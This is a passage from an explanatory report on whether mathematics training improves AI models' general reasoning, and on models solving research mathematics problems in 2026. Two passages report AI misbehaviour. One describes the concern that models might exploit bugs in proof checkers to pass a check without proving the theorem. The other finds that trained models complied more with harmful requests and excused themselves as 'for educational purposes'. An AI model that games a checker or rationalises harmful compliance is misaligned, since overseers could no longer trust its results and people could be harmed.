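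The index is calculated by dividing by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain can also inflate the index. A third copy of the model was trained to imitate solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning at length. It improved by less than 5 points in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.

Plain differences in points avoid these problems. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores by an average of 26 points. With ACPBench and CoQA excluded, it raised the other reasoning scores by 9.5 points and the non-reasoning scores by 4. This is still useful transfer, but the model improved much more in mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

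### The audit of existing models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had already trained to reason, and they list the index for 15 of them. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. On other reasoning tasks, it was positive for 14 of the 15. The study's claim that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains therefore applies much more to conversation and instruction-following than to science or programming.

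Some of the positive numbers mean very little. The smallest reinforcement learning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an index of 104.5 for non-reasoning tasks. Its CoQA score rose only from 0.3 to 1.3 percent and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its other two scores fell slightly.

The two groups also differed in their starting models. All six reinforcement learning models started as plain text predictors, but seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that already followed instructions well, so their scores could fall further. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, fell from 80.0 percent on IFEval to 47.7, almost exactly the score of the plain version of the same model. The one reinforcement learning model with a negative index, DAPO-Qwen-32B, also fits this explanation, because it started with an unusually high IFEval score of 83.8 and dropped to 59.8. Not all the models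 trained only on mathematics, since one data set, General-Reasoner, includes chemistry and business.

The controlled comparison does not have these faults, because both copies started from the same model. It is much better evidence that the training method matters than the audit is.

### Why imitation did so much damage

Huan and colleagues measured how far training had changed the models by comparing their next-word probabilities before and after. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged. On IFEval's instructions, it was 0.019 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy trained to imitate short solutions.

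In one test, researchers asked for a resignation email with its title in double angular brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The copy trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote a usable email, but left out the brackets. The copy trained to imitate long mathematics solutions deliberated about what the instructions meant, repeated itself for thousands of words and never wrote the email. Its habit of reasoning at length had carried over to a task where it didn't help.

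The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training rather than to rewards as such, because supervised learning also transferred well when it was on-policy. This is plausible because a model already gives fairly high probability to the words in its own solutions, so learning from them requires only small changes. Learning from another model's solutions may require large changes, which can disturb unrelated abilities.

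Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that Huan and colleagues had stopped the imitation training too early, after one and a half passes through the examples. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 long solutions, also written by Qwen3-32B, and after one pass they too found weak transfer and some losses. But when they continued for eight passes, many scores fell at first and then rose well above where they had started.

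To check whether repetition helped or just more training, they compared schedules with the same number of updates to the model:

| Test | Before training | 20,000 solutions, once | 2,500 solutions, eight times | 20,000 solutions, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

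The second and third columns of results give the fairest comparison, because those two schedules also processed the same total of 20,000 solutions, counting repeats. Studying 2,500 solutions eight times worked better than studying 20,000 once. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept following unproductive ideas. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same number of updates, and it did worse than imitation on all five reasoning tests. They do not conclude that imitation is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. Their experiments show that imitating mathematical solutions need not damage a model, so Huan and colleagues' result applies to short imitation training rather than to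 imitation in general.

### Long solutions and short ones

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of learning mathematics, using 5 mathematical and 8 general benchmarks for the older methods and a smaller selection for the newer ones:

- Further training on mathematical text had mixed effects. One model improved on 6 of the 8 general benchmarks and another on 4.
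- Training on questions and answers from science and engineering as well as mathematics raised 4 of the 8 scores.
- Imitating short solutions raised one model's GSM8K score from 40.7 to 72.4 percent but lowered 6 of its 8 general scores.
- Imitating long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, mostly helped.
- Reinforcement learning mostly helped, with some exceptions. One model's score on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, fell from 64.0 to 50.6.

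The best example of training on long solutions is LIMO, a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained to imitate only 817 of them, all in mathematics. It improved on all six general tests that Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave it. Its score on logic-grid puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, rose from 26.4 to 44.5 percent. The model couldn't have learned much new mathematics from 817 problems, so it had probably learned to work differently. Its average answer to a set of logical reasoning questions grew from about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,300.

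Another experiment kept the questions and changed only the solutions. A similar model, s1.1, had been trained on 1,000 long solutions, most of them in mathematics. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten these to about 400 tokens each and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. The new copy did worse than the starting model on 5 of the 6 general tests, while s1.1 had done better than it on 5 of them. The subject was the same in both cases, so the style of the solutions must have made the difference.

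Ren and colleagues took this idea further with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 34 from 3, 5, 8 and 2, for example, a player might try (8 − 2) × 5 + 3, get 33, and have to go back before finding 8 × 5 − 3 × 2. Although the game needs only arithmetic, training the 14-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions raised its GPQA Diamond score from 44.1 to 53.0 and its AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7. The gains seem to come from habits of trying, checking and backtracking rather than from mathematical knowledge.

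This partly supports Bubeck's comparison of models to students who learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically. But the same habits helped less on tasks without a definite answer. On AlpacaEval, where a program rates replies to everyday requests, the model scored 1.42 after imitating long mathematical solutions. A copy that imitated only the tidy final part of the same solutions scored 2.11. Both versions beat the base model's 0.53, perhaps only because they had learned to answer in the orderly style of Qwen3-32B.

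Persistence can also carry over to situations where developers do not want it. After training on the long solutions, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. They tended to start with a warning, then give an excuse for helping, such as "for educational purposes". These excuses appeared in 67 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 31 percent after training on the short versions and 6 percent before either kind of training.

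The size of a gain also depends on the test conditions. Two teams used GPQA Diamond to test LIMO and the model it was trained from. Huan and colleagues measured a rise from 40.4 to 62.3 percent, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured a rise from 50.0 to 55.1 percent. The second team cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered LIMO's score but does not explain why the starting scores differ by almost 10 points.

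### Which subjects gain from mathematics?

Cheng and colleagues compared mathematics with other training subjects using GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train separate 7- and 32-billion-parameter copies of Qwen2.5 on each set. They also trained copies on all 18,000 problems together.

A program could check most of the answers. For programming it ran the model's code on test cases, and for science a small language model judged whether the answer agreed with the known one. Training on mathematics had these effects elsewhere:

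| Domain | Typical task | Effect of training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write a function that passes a set of tests | Clear gains, mostly on easier problems |
| Science | Answer a graduate-level question | Clear gains |
| Logic | Solve a logic-grid puzzle | Little or none |
| Simulation | Predict a program's output without running it | Little or none |
| Tables | Answer a question about a financial table | Little or none |

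The model improved substantially in the last three domains only when it trained on them. Copies trained on the mixture did about as well in each domain as copies trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

Training on programming or science also improved performance in mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that mathematics has a unique power to teach reasoning. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, imitating solutions to programming problems raised the AIME score from 14.7 to 60.3, about nine-tenths of the gain from imitating solutions to mathematics problems.

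Cheng and colleagues think that models improve easily at mathematics, programming and science because their pretraining data already included a great deal about these subjects. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much pretraining data covered each subject. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of the team work, concludes that what people call reasoning in AI is a collection of separate skills.

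The finding about logic also conflicts with LIMO's large gain on logic-grid puzzles. Cheng and colleagues tested several reinforcement learning models with 32 billion parameters on their own version of these puzzles:

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) | GURU-32B (six domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.5 | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.7 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
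| HumanEval | 84.3 | 81.3 | 90.9 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 63.3 | 69.0 | 82.0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0.5 | 1.2 | 45.2 |
| Mixed new questions (LiveBench) | 28.8 | 28.3 | 34.3 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero scored by far the highest in mathematics and also the highest in science, but it scored almost nothing on the logic puzzles. The puzzle scores are suspiciously low, because the marking gave partial credit and even random guesses should place some people in the right houses. The models may have failed to write their answers in the required format. LIMO, by contrast, started from a model that already followed instructions and could solve a quarter of the puzzles. Whether training on mathematics helps with logic may therefore depend on what the model could do beforehand.

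A model trained mainly on hard mathematics problems can do better at competition mathematics but worse at programming than one trained on a full range. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5 model on each set of problems. The version trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7 percent compared with 15.8) but lower on the programming test HumanEval (73.1 compared with 82.3).

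### New abilities or old ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this kind of training adds no new reasoning ability. It only makes a model more likely to find solutions that it could already have produced. The evidence comes from pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

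pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, its average score has risen from 16 to 45 percent. With 200 attempts at each, the base model has a 98 percent chance of solving both (1 − 0.98^200), while the trained model still solves only A. By this measure, training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

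The study found the same pattern in real models. Given enough attempts, base models caught up with the trained ones, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training continued. It also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Random rewards raised scores mainly in Qwen models that had probably seen the test problems, which also suggests that training sometimes only brings out what a model has already learned.

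Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with their GURU models and found that the result depends on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one did not catch up within the range they tested. On logic-grid puzzles, training increased the number of problems that both models could solve. Raising the randomness of the trained models' answers also improved their results at high *k*, so part of the apparent narrowing comes from the sampling settings. The puzzle result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics can do so, because these models' training included such puzzles.

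There is also some evidence that training on logic puzzles can widen the range of mathematics problems a model can solve. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training on logic puzzles but no further mathematics. The share of very hard olympiad problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose by 7 percentage points after it imitated puzzle solutions, and by another 6 after reinforcement learning. Their full method raised the share from 16 to 36 percent. The base model might still have matched these results if given more than 32 attempts.

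Even if training on mathematics only brings out abilities a model already has, it can matter a great deal by making the model more reliable on its first attempt. That reliability matters most for tasks such as planning a wedding, where no checker can pick the right answer out of 200 attempts as it can in mathematics. But if training only brings out existing abilities, that would limit what mathematics can do for general reasoning, because a model could not gain an ability from practice in mathematics unless its earlier training had already supplied most of it.

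### How far do the results extend to larger models?

R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the largest model in these experiments. Among the models tested, larger ones usually gained more. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same long solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on a wide range of tasks, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model hardly improved or got worse, even at mathematics. It copied the length of the solutions without learning to use it. In Huan and colleagues' audit, s1.1's index for other reasoning was −25 with 7 billion parameters and 13 with 32 billion.

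This trend may not extend to the leading models of 2026. A stronger model may be better at applying what it learns from mathematics, or it may already check its work and backtrack, and so have less to gain. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern across domains at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone does not make mathematics a substitute for practice in other subjects. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, though *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma to the comparison and argues that the conflicting findings on transfer can be reconciled.

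Small experiments show that a model can improve greatly at mathematics while getting worse at following instructions or writing programs, so a higher mathematics score does not guarantee better reasoning elsewhere. They cannot show how much mathematics contributed to a leading model trained on many subjects at once.

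## What did AI systems achieve in research mathematics in 2026, and how?

Between May and November 2026, language models solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Unlike olympiad problems, which some students can solve in a few hours, these problems had no known answers, and nobody knew whether existing methods were enough to find them.

### From May to September

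On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, while four points at the corners of a diamond made from two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 give five. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than he conjectured. Williams calls it the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

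Around August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten problems by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Three of them were:

- **Sphere packing.** How densely can equal balls fill a space with many dimensions? The model proved new upper limits.
- **Coloured triangles.** Someone joins every pair of points with a line in one of *k* colours. How many points make a triangle with three sides of the same colour unavoidable? With two colours the answer is six. The model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially with *k*.
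- **Non-sofic groups.** A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Nobody knew whether every group is sofic, and the model constructed one that isn't.

OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) takes this as the cost per problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests it is the total. He also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. People turned the arguments into papers with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

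In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The solution took 10,000 AI agents working together and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

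Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on a rival proof, and a dispute over credit followed. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that mathematicians had begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. On November 20 he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, produced using Claude, in which the flow breaks down without outside force acting on the fluid.

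### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. The figures below come from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
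| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 |
| Papers on those problems | 722 |
| Share of the 372 reported as fully solved | 63 percent |
| Share of the 372 solved in special cases | 27 percent |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42 percent |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |

Williams gives a total of 706 results without explaining what it counts. It probably counts papers rather than problems, since it is close to the number of papers. By OpenAI's figures, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it attempted, and made some progress on another 3 percent.

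Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. The average excludes failures. If each failure took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation for every result it could report. That is still tiny compared with the effort it put into Navier–Stokes a month earlier.

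One of the papers settles a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Hilbert asked for a procedure that could tell whether any equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, as this one does with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists, but the same question about fractions remained open. The usual plan was to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions using equations alone, which nobody could do. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same release.

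### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann thought very likely, is that all these other points have a real part of 1/2.

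Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what the hypothesis implies for prime numbers. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, which is 129 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

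OpenAI's October release had already included a partial result, a 199-page paper in which the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly *n*^(7/8). For primes up to 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^12. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined getting this far without proving the whole hypothesis. A different company's model produced the full proof six weeks later.

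#### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge's four-page note describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which had settled a simpler version of the hypothesis. That version concerns the number of solutions to certain equations in finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, even when a root where it vanishes *m* times is counted *m* times. So if someone can construct a polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes ten times at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

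The difficulty is that ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. In passages reproduced by Mowshowitz, Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then got much further than he had. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000.

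This account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. In it, he and Claude both play a substantial part. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair to The Washington Post as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

#### How volunteers checked 17 million lines

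The proof consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Volunteers could check whether it was correct without having to read the files, and within a day they established that it met the four conditions for a valid Lean proof.

They first confirmed that the proof established the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Because this statement predated the proof, Alpöge and Claude could not have substituted an easier one without someone noticing. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file, and two independent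 programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records many of the other checks. The proof used a byte-for-byte copy of the official Mathlib, and its main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file that lists its logical steps and contains no program that could interfere with a checker. One checker, nanoda, accepted the file after 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it after just over three.

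In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any model try this without being asked. He responded to the bugs by giving his new proof checker, con-leche, a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

#### Why no readable proof came with it

Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". He admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, so he could not write a short version himself. He expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly.

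Several mathematicians objected. Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

### Do language models only find counterexamples?

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), written a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Timothy Gowers tried to work out which problems suit language models. He had marked AlphaProof's olympiad proofs in 2024, and had not necessarily expected to see the problem of the coloured triangles solved in his lifetime. Still, he doubted that models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so quickly that, if they were, they would have produced far more results. Eight weeks later OpenAI published results on 372 problems. This weakens his argument, although the model produced no reportable results on nine-tenths of the problems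 it tried.

One popular theory was that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. Many conjectures are claims that every object of some kind has a certain property, and a single object without it disproves such a claim. Gowers agreed that almost all the most famous problems models had solved by August were of this kind, including the non-sofic group and the arrangements of points that refuted Erdős's conjecture. In the triangle problem, the model had to show that certain colourings avoid a single-coloured triangle. If the theory were right, the results might reflect little more than a fast search through candidates.

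Gowers objected that models had also proved difficult general statements, and that it is hard to define a counterexample precisely. He illustrated the second point with a theorem by Ivan Vinogradov, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, as 35 is the sum of 5, 7 and 23. The opposite claim is that for every number *N*, however large, some odd number above *N* is not such a sum. Vinogradov's theorem provides an *N* for which this fails, so formally he found a counterexample. But nobody would describe his work that way, because he proved something about all large odd numbers, and the value of *N* came out of the details at the end.

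Anyone who holds the theory therefore has to say which part of the work it covers and why a language model should be good at that part. Gowers admitted he had no good classification of his own.

Later results count strongly against the theory. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. The share depends on the definition, but no reasonable definition would include most of the rest. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could have proved it. Even in August, the new limits on sphere packing applied to every possible packing.

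More plausibly, the models are good at combining known methods in long arguments. The paper on zeros above 7/8 introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but its main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison work together. The ingredients Alpöge lists for the Riemann proof come from across number theory. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said people prize the hypothesis because they expect a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Claude's use of theta lifts looks more like a new connection. Either way, finding it took more than repeating a standard technique, and it is much better evidence of originality than AlphaProof's long analysis of cases at the 2024 olympiad.

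### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. For most of history, mathematicians could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and others could then use those ideas elsewhere. A proof also lets readers see for themselves that a theorem holds. De Toffoli and Duede think the recent AI proofs fail to do this. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine, saying that the purpose of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof doesn't.

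But De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A formal proof is more dependable in this respect. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can use Sutherland's instructions to repeat the check in a few minutes, and they have to trust the checking program but not Alpöge or Claude.

Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without understanding its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis, all of which now hold unconditionally. Volunteers have already combined the 17-million-line Lean proof with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. They did not need to understand the Lean proof to do this. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal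 for his work on primes, told Nature that once people understand the proof, it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics.

The dispute is mostly about what people gain from a proof, so it is weak evidence of how able the model is. The unpublished draft is more relevant. Some of its length must come from the difficulty of the mathematics, but if Alpöge is right that the argument can be made much shorter, Claude also failed to pick out what a reader would need. Similarly, OpenAI promised better exposition after its October release. The models seem to have been much better at finding proofs than at explaining them.

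### Checking, repeated attempts and the choice of problems

A system that fails on nine problems out of ten would be of limited use without a reliable check, because people would have to sort its successes from its failures themselves. Some mathematical answers are easy to test, such as a number proposed as a counterexample. But *FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes a benchmark of 68 open problems, points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. The benchmark therefore requires a proof or disproof of the conjecture written in Lean, and accepts any that passes the check.

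Formalizing a breakthrough, however, is essentially a separate project from making it, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI's model found its August results before translating them into Lean, whereas AlphaProof had searched for its proofs in Lean from the start. The models of 2026 could find long arguments without a checker approving each step, and the checker then showed which were sound. By Aaronson's account, as of November 20 people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that came with one had needed retracting.

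OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but in October it mostly assigned one agent to each problem on a list of 4,000. A list that long gives a model many chances at a problem that happens to suit it, so the 372 results are not evidence that it could solve any particular problem someone chose. The Riemann proof is less open to this doubt, because people had singled out that problem long before a model solved it.

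People also chose all these questions, as they had chosen the Robbins conjecture that EQP proved in 1996. Erdős, Hilbert, Riemann and others had stated them precisely, and generations of mathematicians had judged them worth solving. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge also chose the approach, giving Claude the simplified setting and the two ideas to combine. Nobody has reported what Claude would have done with only the statement of the hypothesis.

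## How broad are the abilities of the systems that solved those problems?

The models that solved research problems in 2026 can also write software, operate computers and answer medical questions. The fairest way to judge their breadth is to compare a model's mathematics with its other work, but companies often do their mathematics with versions that the public cannot use. OpenAI obtained its August results with an internal version of Astra. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that "an unreleased research version of Claude" raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis. Comparing OpenAI's results with public models' scores therefore means comparing different versions, and the same may be true of Anthropic's result.

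### GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and elsewhere

Both kinds of result exist for the public model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces two theorems about gaps between primes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other theorem, about unusually large gaps, improves part of a bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

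OpenAI also published scores for Astra and other public models, including these, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 7.8 | 30.2 | – | – | 99.9 |
| Scientific computing tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
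| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1 | 26.9 | 17.4 | 31.4 | 41.4 |
| Changes to software (FrontierCode 1.1) | 47.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Professional questions about health (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 63.4 |
| Expert questions in many subjects, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | – | 63.6 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 57.2 |

Astra ranked first in mathematics and in four of the other six rows, which fits the ranking claim. The other models fit it less well. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 had the same mathematics score, but 5.1 scored more than twice as high on scientific computing and nearly twice as high on office workflows. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest mathematics score of the five but beat Fable 5 on both of those tests. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Astra scored within 0.2 points of each other on FrontierCode, although their mathematics scores ranged from 73 to 98.

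Astra scored lower (61.2) than all three Claude models, including Opus 5 (63.1), on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, but among these five, mathematical performance alone predicted little about performance in several other kinds of work.

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was also very uneven, with gains of 15 points in mathematics, 42 in scientific computing, 23 in office workflows and only 3 in health. OpenAI gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so its better office work may not have come from better mathematics.

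The largest jump was on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark puts a model in small games without telling it the rules, and scores it higher for finishing them in fewer actions. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI ran Astra with software that changes two settings. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target the games, but they may account for some of the jump.

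This is good evidence that a model can do very well at something other than proofs and programs. But the games still have exact rules, and a player sees the effect of each move at once, while an office worker who misunderstands a request may not find out for days.

### Longer tasks and ordinary work

In October, Cognition, a coding company, released FrontierCode 2.0, a harder version of its software test. The test grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it, a stricter standard than whether the program runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

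*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's estimates of models' time horizons in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR usually defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and most of the tasks involve software, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,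 though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the finding mainly affects comparisons with early models.

Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion, but only an enormous error would explain all of it.

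Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they belong to the families behind the Riemann proof and OpenAI's August results. The models are currently weak at the kind of work that many office employees do every day, although one organisation's tasks and standards may not be typical.

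### Judgement and persuasion

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

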